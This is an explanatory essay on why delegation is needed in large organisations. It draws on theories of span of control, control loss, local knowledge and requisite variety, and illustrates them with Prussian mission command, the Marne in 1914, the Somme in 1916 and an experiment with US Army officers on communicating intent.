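# Delegation and the limits of top-down control

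## Why one person cannot direct thousands

Delegation means giving a subordinate a task together with the authority to make some of the choices in it. Every large organisation depends on it. The head of an army, a ministry or a company can set aims, appoint people and give orders, but cannot decide everything that the people at the bottom do. Writers on administration have tried to explain why for about a century. Soldiers and management theorists pointed to how few people one person can supervise, and later readers looked to psychology to explain that limit. Economists asked what a superior can know, and how much of an order still reaches the people at the bottom. Some of these explanations are much stronger than others.

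A superior is whoever gives an order, and a subordinate is the person or machine that receives it. A level is one step in the hierarchy between them, so an order to someone three levels below is handed down three times.

### The control loop

Direct control is a loop with four steps. The superior observes an individual's situation, chooses that individual's action, transmits the choice and checks the result. The loop then starts again because the action has changed the situation. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, uses a similar loop as its model of command, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). According to the doctrine, the side in a fight that completes the loop faster gains an advantage with each cycle, while the slower side's actions fit the real situation less and less. The same can happen without an enemy, for example when a fire spreads before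 an order arrives.

A superior can easily observe, choose, give orders and check the results with three subordinates in one room, but each of these four steps breaks down with thousands. A squad leader sees most of what matters directly, while a general relies on reports, which leave out some of what people on the spot sense and make it harder to tell how certain they were. Everyone who passes a report on also distorts and delays it a little. Choosing breaks down because one person makes decisions one at a time, so subordinates have to wait. Orders are distorted and delayed on the way down, just as reports are on the way up. Checking fails because it requires the superior to observe every subordinate again, when there were already too many to observe the first time.

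Commanders can shorten the loop at chosen points by sending a trusted officer to one event, or pointing a sensor at it, and taking the report directly. Marine doctrine calls this the directed telescope. It works for only a handful of events, and the doctrine warns that careless use damages trust between a commander and the subordinates who are bypassed.

The locus of control is the place in an organisation where someone actually chooses between possible actions. (The psychologist Julian Rotter used the phrase differently, to mean the degree to which people believe that they determine what happens to them.) The locus can differ from one choice to the next, and it need not be where the organisation chart puts it. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, the political scientist Herbert Simon (1946) wrote that a fireman does not decide whether to use a two-inch hose or an extinguisher, because his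 officers decide that for him. The locus of control for that choice lies with the officers, but the fireman presumably decides where to put his feet on the stairs. If an order arrives after the fireman has already acted, the choice was his, even if the chart assigns it to his officers.

### An illustration: ten thousand soldiers

In an invented example with round numbers, a commander leads 10,000 soldiers who each face one choice a minute, and the commander needs ten seconds to settle a choice. Settling one choice for every soldier takes 100,000 seconds, so each soldier hears from the commander about every 28 hours, if the commander never sleeps, and faces more than 1,600 other choices in between. Even at one second per choice, each soldier would wait nearly three hours. To keep up, the commander would have to settle each choice in six thousandths of a second.

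So the commander appoints intermediate leaders. The span of control is the number of subordinates one superior directs without an intermediary. If it is five, 10,000 soldiers need 2,000 leaders, who need 400 leaders above them, and the next levels up have 80, 16 and 4. There are then 2,500 intermediate leaders, and an order from the commander passes through six handovers before it reaches a soldier. If each handover preserves 90% of the commander's purpose, about 53% remains after six. If each handover takes ten minutes, a report up to the commander and an order back take two hours.

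A wider span makes the pyramid flatter:

| | Span of five | Span of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers from commander to soldier | 6 | 4 |
| Intermediate leaders | 2,500 | 1,110 |
| Purpose that arrives, at 90% per handover | 53% | 66% |
| Report up and order back, at ten minutes per handover | 2 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |

The wide span does better in every row, but the comparison overstates its advantage by assuming that a leader with ten subordinates passes on an order as faithfully as a leader with five. If the wider span lowers the fidelity of each handover from 90% to about 85%, the advantage disappears.

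The pyramid also doesn't ease the demand on the commander's attention if the commander still makes every choice. The queue is as long as before, and transmission adds two hours. The 2,500 leaders help only if they make some of the choices themselves. Leaders near the bottom can directly control a few soldiers, but not many more. If each soldier needs one ten-second choice every minute, a leader of five spends 50 seconds of each minute choosing, while a leader of ten would need 100 seconds and fall behind. Researchers do a similar calculation to estimate how many drones one operator can run.

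### How many people one person can direct

People believed that one person could direct about five subordinates before anyone tried to prove it. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921) that the average person can effectively manage three to six others. He thought two branch heads would leave a chief without enough to do, three would keep him fairly busy, and six would give most chiefs a ten-hour day. He also recalled a politician in charge of munitions who gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to himself and nearly died of overwork. Later users of the rule tend to forget Hamilton's qualification that a group can be larger when each member has less responsibility. He therefore recommended groups of about three near the top of an organization and six near the bottom.

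All this was experience and anecdote, and V. A. Graicunas, a management theorist, wanted a proof. He quoted Hamilton's passage at the head of his chapter in the collection by Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937), *Papers on the Science of Administration*. He argued that a superior has to keep track of relationships, which increase faster than the number of subordinates. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them singly, which makes two relationships. He also deals with Dick in Harry's presence and with Harry in Dick's, which makes two more. Dick's view of Harry and Harry's view of Dick bring the total to six.

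For n subordinates there are n single relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships between colleagues. There are also n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, because every group of two or more counts once for each member in it. The sum is

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

By Graicunas's count, a manager with four subordinates has 44 relationships to supervise. The total rises to 100 with five subordinates, 222 with six and 24,708 with twelve. He remarked that figures like these explain many notorious military disasters, but he gave no examples.

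The formula counts possible relationships, most of which never come into play. A manager with six subordinates does not attend to all 222, because most of the possible groups among them never meet. Graicunas partly conceded this objection by writing of "possible" relationships and exempting routine work and work in which subordinates are not involved in each other's tasks. He noted that a British divisional commander in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but that three of them led uniform infantry brigades with no regular dealings between them.

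A worse problem is that his ceiling rests on circular reasoning. To get from the formula to a recommended span, Graicunas assumed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. Those are exactly the counts for four subordinates, and his answer was "most probably, only four". His analysis still supports a more modest but useful conclusion, that where the subordinates' work interlocks, each addition increases the superior's load more than the one before.

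Graicunas also drew on psychology, citing a "span of attention" of about six digits. This argument seemed stronger after the psychologist George Miller published *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller argued that immediate memory and the ability to judge single stimuli both severely limit how much information people can take in, and that people stretch these limits by grouping items into larger units, or chunks. Later work lowered the limit to about four items when experimenters minimise help from long-term memory and from grouping. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* cites this result, from Nelson Cowan, alongside Miller's seven.

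A memory limit of four or seven items does not imply a limit of four or seven subordinates, partly because the memory limit varies with the task. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews experiments by Chen and Cowan, who found a limit of about three chunks when people could not rehearse silently, and of six chunks or eight words in other conditions. Psychologists still dispute whether memory has a fixed number of slots or a shared resource that leaves less for each item as more are added, as *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains.

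More important, these experiments concern items that a person holds in mind for moments. A superior does not hold all subordinates in mind at once, and can write things down. A chunk also has no fixed size, so a company of 150 soldiers may be one chunk to a colonel. Miller himself suspected, at the end of his paper, that the recurring seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

The US Army Research Institute came to a similar view when the Army was considering removing layers of command. In *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon*, Ford, Mullen and Christ (1998) argue that the "rule of five" rests on outdated ideas of information processing, since standard procedures, similar tasks and clear communication let people get round limits that once looked fixed. They proposed seven factors that change the workable span, including the task, the technology, how long a unit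 has served together and how many outside organisations it must deal with, and interviewed 55 officers about them. The officers found the factors useful for discussing the problem. This is weak evidence for any particular factor and gives no figure for the workable span, but it fits Hamilton's forgotten by-law better than it fits Graicunas's formula.

Practice has nevertheless stayed close to the old rule. A US Army battalion of 300 to 1,000 soldiers has four to six companies (Lancaster, 2011, *Improved AF Squadron Command Structure for Leadership, Accountability, and Efficiency*).

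### Narrow spans or few levels

Simon had a different objection to the span of control. He compared the principles of administration to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. Textbooks told managers to keep spans narrow and also to limit the number of levels a matter passes through before anyone acts on it. But in an organisation of a given size, narrower spans require more levels.

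Simon illustrated the point with two proposals for a small health department. In one, eleven employees all report to the health officer, who is overwhelmed by detail, and the remedy is to appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the other, the department already has both, approvals take too long, and the remedy is to abolish the two posts so that nine people report to the health officer directly. Each proposal sounds reasonable on its own. Simon argued that in a large organisation with narrow spans, every contact between members has to go up to a common superior and come back down as an order, while a superior with too many subordinates loses control of them. He also objected that advocates of narrow spans had recommended three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining how they arrived at the number. Graicunas had offered an explanation, but as we have seen, he assumed the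 number at the start.

Choosing between the two proverbs requires knowing how much control is lost at each level. The economist Oliver Williamson showed how to calculate this in a 1967 paper, which *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes at length. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Control loss is the part of the purpose that fails to reach the bottom as orders and reports pass through levels. If the fraction is the same at each level, multiplying it across the levels gives the 53% in the example.

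Williamson saw two causes of control loss. Each new level means that every message must be passed on one more time. And a superior who is already fully occupied cannot take in more information, so running a larger organisation means knowing less about each part of it. Control would be lost even if everyone shared the superior's aims, and the loss is worse when they do not.

His evidence for distortion came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage or redraw a picture one after another, each working from the previous version. After eighteen redrawings, an owl had become a recognisable cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites. Participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. An army differs somewhat from such a chain because an officer can keep the written order and ask the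 sender what it means.

If each manager directs five people with 90% control, adding a level multiplies the workforce at the bottom by five but useful output by only 4.5. Wages grow faster than output, so at some number of levels the firm should stop growing.

Other economists disputed this result. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the length of the hierarchy does not limit an organization's size if employees cannot tell when someone is watching them. In effect, a superior can make surprise checks instead of checking everything. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that errors add up along the chain instead of compounding, and that good monitoring can reduce them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, objecting to the second that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That objection seems too quick, because a subordinate who knows the purpose of a message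 can repair it. A lieutenant who receives a garbled map reference, but knows that the order is about holding the bridge, can use the map to correct it. A model with one constant fraction per level leaves out such repairs.

There is some evidence that the amount of control lost between levels depends on what the superior tries to control. *Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* tested this with 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Control over behaviour, meaning how people do their work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, while control over output passed through three levels with relatively little loss. The paper's explanation is that local conditions determine how closely a manager supervises behaviour, so the levels above have little to pass down. Questionnaires measure control only roughly, but the difference is sharp, and it suggests that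 a superior who wants to reach the bottom of a hierarchy should specify results.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn take the pessimistic case further with a simulation in which a superior with a slightly false picture asks slightly wrong questions, receives worse answers and gives worse orders. Control collapsed within 100 decision periods in eight of ten runs. The collapse depended on the assumption that distortion grows more than proportionally as the superior's requests get worse. When distortion grew only in proportion, control varied but did not collapse. The result suggests that checking may fail because it relies on the same channel it is meant to check.

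### What the top cannot know or match

Even if every message arrived intact, the superior would still lack knowledge that nobody sends. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against the central planning of economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He described knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine is standing idle, that a colleague has an unused skill, or that a steamer will sail half empty next week. Only the person or machine on the spot has this local knowledge, often briefly and often in a form that is hard to report. People can put it to use only if they make the decisions that depend on it, or at least take an active part in them.

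Better reporting does not solve this problem. To give a central authority statistics it can handle, someone has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. A modern headquarters could ask for the raw pictures instead, but someone would then have to look at them all, and the commander's ten-second limit would apply again.

Hayek argued that central planning is difficult because circumstances change. If things went on as expected, a planner could write a detailed plan and let people follow it. This applies outside economics too, so direct control from the top is most plausible in stable, repetitive work and least plausible in a battle.

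Hayek was equally clear that local knowledge is not enough. The "man on the spot" sees his own surroundings but also needs to know how his choice fits into everything else. In a market, he can learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A battalion has no such price for a bridge, and an organisation that delegates decisions must find another way to tell people what is happening elsewhere. Hayek, who was writing about markets, does not suggest one.

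W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, put a limit on control that does not depend on anyone's psychology. In Ashby (1956), *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, regulation is a game. The world makes a move, a disturbance; the regulator sees it and makes a move in reply; a table gives the outcome. The regulator wants the outcome to stay the same whatever the world does. Ashby considered tables in which the same reply to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. If the world has nine moves and the regulator has three, then the best possible play still leaves at least nine divided by three, or three, different outcomes. To get down to one, the regulator needs nine replies. With variety, the number of distinguishable possibilities, on a logarithmic scale, this is the law of requisite variety:

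variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of the regulator's replies.

By Ashby's law of requisite variety, nobody can regulate more than they can take in and send out. One of his exercises applies this to a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million. Even if he knew everything, he could dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits. On these invented figures, he can answer less than 4% of what the enemy can do. Ashby also considered Hitler's control over Germany, which people commonly called total. By the same law it amounted to one man's power, though Ashby left it to the future to test whether that was true.

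Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001) points out that popular versions of the law, which require a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, ignore buffering, a system's capacity to absorb some disturbances without responding. A bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated world. An army can likewise ignore most of what an enemy might do, because most of it does no harm. But someone must respond to whatever the buffer does not absorb, and one general has too few responses. Delegation uses the variety of his soldiers, who have thousands of pairs of eyes and can make thousands of different moves at once.

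### Four partial substitutes

Martin van Creveld, a military historian whom the Marine doctrine quotes, held that an organisation with too little information for its task can respond only by processing more information or by arranging itself and the task to need less. Direct control from the top relies on processing more. Organisations that rely on it less use four devices, usually in combination. None of these relieves the superior of blame. According to Swain and Pierce's *The Officer at Work* (2017), a commander in the American forces who grants authority to subordinates keeps full responsibility for everything the force does.

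A statement of intent gives the result wanted and the reason for it, but leaves the method open. An order such as "Keep them off the bridge until dark, so that the convoy can get away" covers situations that nobody foresaw, and it remains useful after being passed on imperfectly more often than a list of movements does. Armies that command in this way call it mission command. Subordinates need judgement and must want what their superior wants, because control passes to them and they are free to make bad choices as well as good ones.

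A protocol is a procedure agreed beforehand that sets out how subordinates should act or coordinate without a new order. For example, when two ships under power meet head-on at sea, each turns to starboard without waiting for instructions from an admiral. Whoever made the rule had time to think and decided for a whole class of cases at once. Following a protocol takes almost no effort and little judgement, but the people who write it can provide only for situations they expect.

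Shared information is a record or picture of the situation, such as a wall map or a common radio channel, that many members can read, and often update, without going through the superior. It comes closest to doing what prices do in Hayek's market, because people on the spot can use it to learn what is happening elsewhere. It also avoids the need to go up to a common superior, which Simon complained about. But it doesn't show people how to respond to what they see, and an outdated picture misleads all its readers at once.

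A veto is the power to forbid or stop an action without choosing what happens instead. It suits a superior with little attention to spare, who can leave most actions alone and step in at a few. But someone must still notice the action, and the veto must arrive before it is too late. That loop takes two hours in the force of 10,000, so a veto is useless over choices that fall due every minute. It can work where the action is rare and the subordinate has to wait for permission. Even then it can only prevent actions, so a commander with no other power could stop the guns from firing but not aim them.

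## Army command by orders and by intent: Prussia, the Somme and a modern test

Frederick the Great of Prussia could direct a battle from a hill because his armies, usually 20,000 to 40,000 men, fought in close lines that he could see. The armies of the next century were far larger and spread out to find food and to survive fire from better rifles. After Napoleon crushed the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, reformers rebuilt their army around a General Staff, a body of specially educated officers who advised commanders. Over the following decades, the army came to expect subordinates to act on their superior's intent when no order could reach them. Germans later named this Auftragstaktik, or "mission tactics", and English-speaking armies call their own versions mission command.

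### What a Prussian order contained

Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the General Staff from 1857 to 1888, set out the method in his *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869. He wrote that commanders should order no more than is absolutely necessary and should not plan beyond what they can foresee. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) quotes him in translation: "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be." Each lower headquarters then added the detail its subordinates needed.

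On 3 August 1870, at the start of the war with France, the royal headquarters sent such an order to the Prussian First Army in a telegram of about 80 words in English translation. In it, headquarters told the army's commander, General von Steinmetz, that the French were advancing slowly, where the neighbouring Second Army expected to assemble, and where it would assemble instead if the French advanced faster. The two armies were to fight the coming battle together, the Third Army would cross the frontier the next day, and a general offensive would follow. The only direct instruction was to concentrate towards the town of Tholey on 4 August. Steinmetz had to work out the roads, the order of march and the formations himself.

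According to *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rosseels, 2012), Moltke wanted large formations to receive general directives from which they could plan for themselves, while units below the army corps received specific orders with times and places. He warned superiors at every level against meddling, because a leader who keeps interfering does other people's work, loses their help, and ends up with more to do than he can manage.

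A German essay on the art of command, translated by the newsletter Tactical Notebook, shows why an order's purpose matters more than the instruction. A regimental commander wants his left flank covered, so he tells his third battalion to occupy Cherry Hill and protect the flank. When the regiment moves on, the battalion's commander can keep protecting it only by disobeying the order to occupy the hill. If the order had been only to cover the flank, he could have followed the regiment without a new one. The essay's advice, given in *Commander's Intent*, is to write every order as if the messenger carrying a correction will never arrive.

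Sonnenberger reconstructs the limits of this freedom from the regulations and from how officers behaved. A subordinate could always choose the method. He could abandon the mission only if the situation had changed fundamentally, he had to act quickly and he could not reach his superior. The test was whether the superior would still have given the order had he known what was going to happen. An officer who deviated had to report it as soon as he could and answer for the result. Some officers went further and acted outside their superior's purpose, to seize a chance nobody had imagined or to save a unit from pointless destruction. The limits of that kind of freedom are hard to define in advance.

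Under the infantry regulations of 1906, an officer who failed to act committed a worse fault than one who chose the wrong means. The regulations also warned officers against making arbitrary decisions and confusing thinking they knew better with taking responsibility.

### The training behind the orders

Such short orders worked only if the reader could fill in what the writer had left out. Staff officers learned to do this together at the Kriegsakademie (the army's staff college) and in the General Staff. Moltke also wanted commanders to keep in touch with their neighbours as well as their superiors. He thought orders would be easier to understand the more similarly leaders at different levels saw the situation. He also expected each headquarters to tell its subordinates what the headquarters above it intended, instead of just repeating the instructions it had received.

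Officers also shared a simple rule, to march towards the sound of the guns, so anyone who heard a battle could help concentrate the army without waiting for a messenger. This was useful in Bohemia in 1866, when Prussia fought Austria. By Rosseels's account, Moltke could reach his army commanders only by messenger until the telegraph started working on 2 July, the day before the decisive battle of Königgrätz.

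That evening Prussian patrols found the Austrians. Moltke decided that the First Army should hold them in front while the Second Army struck their right flank, and his order reached the First Army's headquarters at four in the morning. General von Bonin commanded one of the corps due to join the flank attack. A royal aide had left him a letter permitting him to advance before he heard from his direct superior, but he preferred to wait, and his leading troops did not move until half past nine. General Constantin von Alvensleben of the 1st Guards Division had orders to take up a defensive position, but when a neighbouring division asked for help, he marched at once. He arrived in time to relieve Prussian troops who were close to defeat, and the king gave him the country's highest decoration for bravery.

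The General Staff turned stories like this into teaching material, and Sonnenberger found that the staff praised initiative even when the result was bad. In 1864 Prince Friedrich Karl attacked the Danish town of Missunde a day early, failed to take it and lost nearly 200 men. Moltke had thought a river crossing there would be very difficult. In its published case study, the General Staff still commended the prince for his enterprising spirit.

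In the foreword to the 1888 drill regulations, Emperor William II also warned that officers who restricted the freedom the regulations gave their subordinates would face compulsory retirement. Under those regulations, a battalion commander directed a fight by giving his companies missions, and overrode a company only when an obvious mistake might draw the battle in the wrong direction.

Historians disagree about how much the army practised this in 1866. Some of the independence that later writers admired was disobedience by princes and generals who disliked Moltke's plan or did not understand it. Friedrich Karl, who by then commanded the First Army, attacked so early at Königgrätz that he might have lost the battle if the Second Army had arrived an hour later.

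### Battles that nobody ordered

Steinmetz did not follow the telegram of 3 August 1870. Moltke wanted the Second Army to hold the French while Steinmetz's First Army came round their flank. Steinmetz instead moved his troops straight towards the French at Spicheren, across roads that Moltke had reserved for the Second Army, and cut that army's advance troops off from its main body. On 6 August General von Kameke, a divisional commander under Steinmetz and three levels below the king, mistook the French on the heights there for a rearguard and decided to attack. Other Prussian units heard the firing and marched towards it, as they had learned to do. The Prussians won, but they lost two men for every French casualty, and the chance to surround the French near the frontier was gone.

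Much the same happened that day at Wörth. The Crown Prince of Prussia, commanding the Third Army, had planned to fight a day later. When a clash at the outposts grew into a battle, he told General von Kirchbach's corps to break it off. Kirchbach decided to continue, and this battle too ended in victory.

These generals were mostly following Prussian principles. They had found the enemy, stayed in contact and helped their neighbours. But they served a local intent, and none of them could see how their success would affect the larger manoeuvre. Only Moltke's headquarters could see that, so this was also a kind of local knowledge.

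Moltke responded by taking back some decisions. Only the royal headquarters could now assign or change which roads each army marched on, because two armies cannot decide separately which of them uses a road. From 11 August he restricted the First and Second Armies more tightly, while the Third kept most of its freedom. Steinmetz hid the location of his headquarters to preserve his own freedom. On 18 August he launched a premature frontal attack near Gravelotte that Sonnenberger calls an unnecessary slaughter, and the king removed him the following month. After the pursuit of the French began, all the armies again received general directives.

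So Moltke varied how much he delegated, tightening control where armies competed for the same roads or had to strike together, and loosening it where they operated apart. His successors' teaching emphasized the virtue of initiative more than these restrictions. Sonnenberger notes that a General Staff case study on the frontier battles left out Moltke's criticism of those battles.

### The Marne, 1914

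Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, commanded the German armies at the start of the First World War. He planned to wheel three armies through Belgium into northern France and crush the French army against France's eastern frontier and Switzerland. This plan required far more coordination than the campaign of 1870. Sonnenberger's thesis, *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, argues that the balance between initiative and synchronisation should have changed accordingly.

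Instead, the younger Moltke controlled less than his uncle had. He directed seven armies in the west with no intermediate headquarters to coordinate groups of them. Lower down, according to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, command by intent made German units more flexible and effective during the war, but whole armies that had to wheel together needed coordination from above. For a time he put the right-wing armies under General von Bülow, who was already busy fighting his own battle with the Second Army. According to Roads to the Great War (2024), Moltke's headquarters in Luxembourg was more than 150 miles from the First Army on the outer edge of the wheel, and wireless messages took eight hours, sometimes twelve, to get through. Officers carried the other messages by car.

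The effects began to show in early September. On the 1st and 2nd, headquarters received no report from the First or Second Army. On the evening of the 2nd, Moltke changed the plan largely on suspicion, ordering the Second Army to envelop the French while the First followed to protect its flank. But General von Kluck of the First Army had already turned to attack the French himself, which blocked the Second Army's way and exposed his own flank to Paris. He told headquarters on the 4th. Moltke then ordered both armies to halt and the Third to close a gap in the line, but the Third Army's commander had declared the 5th a day of rest and refused to change it. The gap widened to 30 kilometres. On the same day, the French attacked from Paris.

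Each of these generals knew the broad intent, but they lacked shared information about where the neighbouring armies were and what they were about to do. A lieutenant can choose a sensible route to a bridge without that information, but an army commander needs it before changing direction, because his move can expose a neighbouring army's flank.

On 8 September, Moltke had no clear idea of the battle, so he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch from his staff to tour the armies by car. Hentsch was to be his "directed telescope", observing the armies and reporting back, with some authority to coordinate a retreat. Moltke's instructions were oral and ambiguous, and according to *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* it is still unclear whether Hentsch had the power to order a retreat.

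Hentsch spent the night at Bülow's headquarters, where they discussed the danger of enemy troops entering the gap between the First and Second Armies. Bülow decided to withdraw the next morning, after Hentsch had left. Hentsch reached the First Army around midday, when it was doing well against the French in front of it. He did not see Kluck, but he told the chief of staff, General von Kuhl, that the Second Army was retreating, and in Moltke's name directed the First Army to do the same. Kuhl had spent 22 years on the General Staff, and Hentsch had once served under him. That common background helps to explain how a lieutenant colonel could get an army to retreat after one conversation.

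Sonnenberger writes that, after Hentsch's visit, Moltke decided to retreat. The sequence of events suggests instead that Bülow decided for his own army, that Hentsch and Kuhl then decided for the First Army, and that two days later Moltke was left to order the other armies to withdraw. The French commander, Joffre, had a similar problem and went to see his army commanders himself. The historian Hew Strachan, quoted by HistoryNet, judged the fighting at the Marne indecisive but its effect decisive, since it ended Germany's hope of a quick victory in the west.

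German generals in East Prussia acted just as independently and got away with it. General von François ignored an order to defend Königsberg and attacked the Russians at the frontier. His superiors found out when his artillery asked for more ammunition. A few days later he delayed an attack on his own judgement, and the army's chief of staff had to press him twice to make it. The Germans still won a great victory at Tannenberg. Only one German army was fighting there, over a wide area, so a general who acted on his own was less likely to disrupt anyone else's plan.

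### The Somme, 1 July 1916

British regulations before the war were similar to Prussian ones. Under the *Field Service Regulations* of 1909, an order was to tell the recipient nothing that he could and should arrange for himself. But by 1916 Britain had expanded a small professional army into a mass army of volunteers, many of whom had never fought a major battle. British commanders doubted that the new officers had the training to respond quickly and sensibly to the unexpected. General Sir Henry Rawlinson's Fourth Army and the headquarters below it therefore put much of their effort into long, elaborate plans before the attack on the Somme.

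The artillery bombarded the German trenches for a week, firing about 1.5 million shells. At 7.30 a.m. on 1 July the infantry advanced along a front of about 14 miles. The guns moved their fire from one German line to the next according to a timetable, and the infantry were supposed to arrive behind it. If they were late, the fire moved on and the defenders came up from their dugouts. The infantry had no quick way to call the fire back.

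Commanders depended on reports to learn where the plan needed changing. Signallers had buried telephone cables deep as far as the British front line, but beyond it they had to lay wire across open ground, where shellfire cut it. Portable wireless sets were scarce and heavy. Battalions also used pigeons, lamps, flares, observers in aircraft, and runners, who had to cross the same machine-gun fire as the attackers. Many runners died on the way, and those who got through brought news that was at least an hour old.

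The 36th (Ulster) Division's attack shows the effect of this delay. Its leading troops broke into the strong German position near Thiepval, but the divisions on both sides failed. At about half past eight its commander, General Nugent, asked corps headquarters whether he could hold back his reserve brigade, which was due to advance to the last German line. The corps told him to carry on because it expected new attacks on either flank. About three-quarters of an hour later, it told him to hold the brigade back. Nugent sent the order forward at once, but the brigade had already gone. Some of its men reached their objective about ten minutes ahead of the timetable and had to lie in the open while their own artillery shelled the trench in front of them. Each request and reply was reasonable, and the corps's final decision was right, but the exchange took too long to stop the brigade.

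At Beaumont Hamel a false report did more damage than no report would have done. A white flare was the agreed signal that one of the 29th Division's brigades had reached its first objective. The Germans also used white flares, and when one went up, the division's commander, General de Lisle, took it as evidence of success and sent more battalions forward. One of these, the Newfoundland Regiment, received its order at 8.45. The dead and wounded had blocked the trenches leading to the front line, so at about 9.15 the regiment advanced over open ground from a trench further back. Of roughly 800 men, 68 answered the roll call the next day.

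Headquarters took much longer to learn how heavy the casualties were. Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander-in-chief, wrote in his diary for 1 July that few men of VIII Corps, which attacked at the northern end of the Fourth Army's front, seemed to have left their trenches. The corps had in fact lost about 14,000 men. On 2 July he recorded an estimate of more than 40,000 casualties for the whole army. The official count was eventually 57,470, of whom 19,240 died.

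The attack succeeded at the southern end. British troops took Montauban during the morning, and the French forces next to them also broke through. Patrols found Bernafay Wood, beyond the village, almost empty, but the plan did not call for the infantry to advance any further that day. British troops entered the wood on the night of 3 July and lost six men.

### Command or artillery

Van Creveld made the Somme a central case in *Command in War* (1985). He argued that the British tried to remove uncertainty at the top by deciding as much as possible beforehand and keeping commanders by the telephone. The army then could do little when the plan failed and the phone lines broke. In his view, an army that insists on certainty at headquarters leaves its front-line units less able to cope with uncertainty, so it should let the lowest ranks possible make decisions.

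Later historians doubted that the troops were so tightly controlled. Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson examined the battalion records for *The Somme* (2005). They found that 53 of the 80 battalions in the first attack had crept into no man's land before 7.30 to get closer to the German trenches, and another ten rushed forward from their own parapet. Only 12 walked across at a steady pace, and some of those followed a moving curtain of shellfire and were among the most successful. Local commanders had evidently chosen their own methods. The Fourth Army's tactical notes gave guidance on formations but did not impose one on everybody.

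Prior and Wilson put most of the blame on the artillery. Rawlinson had wanted to seize a shallow strip of ground and hold it. Haig insisted on deeper objectives, which spread the shells over roughly twice the depth and left too few heavy guns to destroy the dugouts or silence the German batteries. If the machine guns survived, it mattered little whether the infantry ran or walked. The ground also favoured the Germans in the north, where they looked down on the attackers and had dug deep into the chalk. In the south, the British and French could observe the German positions better and had far more success against the German guns.

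Artillery explains the first hour better than van Creveld does. The whole Fourth Army had the same command system, yet some divisions took their objectives and others lost thousands of men and gained nothing, so the system alone cannot account for the difference. Artillery explains later events less well, because it did not force de Lisle to send fresh battalions after ones that had already failed, or Rawlinson to leave a nearly empty wood alone. Better command could have saved many of the men who attacked after nine o'clock, but probably few of those who attacked at half past seven.

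Command by intent would have been difficult to adopt because battalion commanders would have needed the years of common training that the Prussians had and the British volunteers lacked. Some superiors also made it harder than necessary. The Ulster Division had ordered its battalion commanders not to go forward with their men. Two of them, Crozier and Bernard, went anyway because they thought their troops would need them. Bernard was killed. Crozier reorganised the men who had lost their leaders and got them moving again.

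### An experiment with American battalions

None of these battles shows how often a subordinate who knows the superior's intent chooses what the superior would have chosen. Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at West Point, and David Woods, who studied how people control complex systems, tested this with serving US Army officers. They describe the experiment in Shattuck and Woods (2000), a chapter in *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*.

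Four battalion commanders took part, each with four of his company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade order for a defensive battle and had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. They believed the exercise was only practice in writing orders.

An investigator read all the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the enemy blocked a company from completing its mission, but the company could still contribute to the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company completed its mission more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The investigator made sure that the statement of intent gave enough information to guide the choice in both cases.

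Each battalion commander explained what he would expect his company commanders to do. The company commanders, who did not hear this, worked through the same surprises while thinking aloud on video. The battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched their intent. Former battalion commanders watched too, as neutral observers. Sixteen company commanders with two surprises each made 32 episodes:

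| What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander saw no match | 15 |
| He saw a match, and the researchers agreed | 11 |
| He saw a match, but the company commander had misread the situation and chose the same action by luck | 3 |
| He saw a match, but the action differed substantially from his own | 3 |

The battalion commanders therefore counted 17 matches out of 32, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods counted 11, or 34%.

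Company commanders who matched tended to start by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the written intent and the procedures in the order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies. Those who did not match generally never mentioned the intent. Some waited for more information, and one began a move he had no time to finish. Others stuck to their assigned mission even though a nearby event had put the whole battalion's aim at risk.

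Woods had seen similar errors in nuclear power plants. He and two colleagues found that some operators kept following a procedure by rote when circumstances had changed, while others adapted without knowing enough to reach the goal. Armies make both mistakes. British brigades on the Somme kept to the timetable after it had stopped making sense, and Kameke improvised at Spicheren without understanding what Moltke needed.

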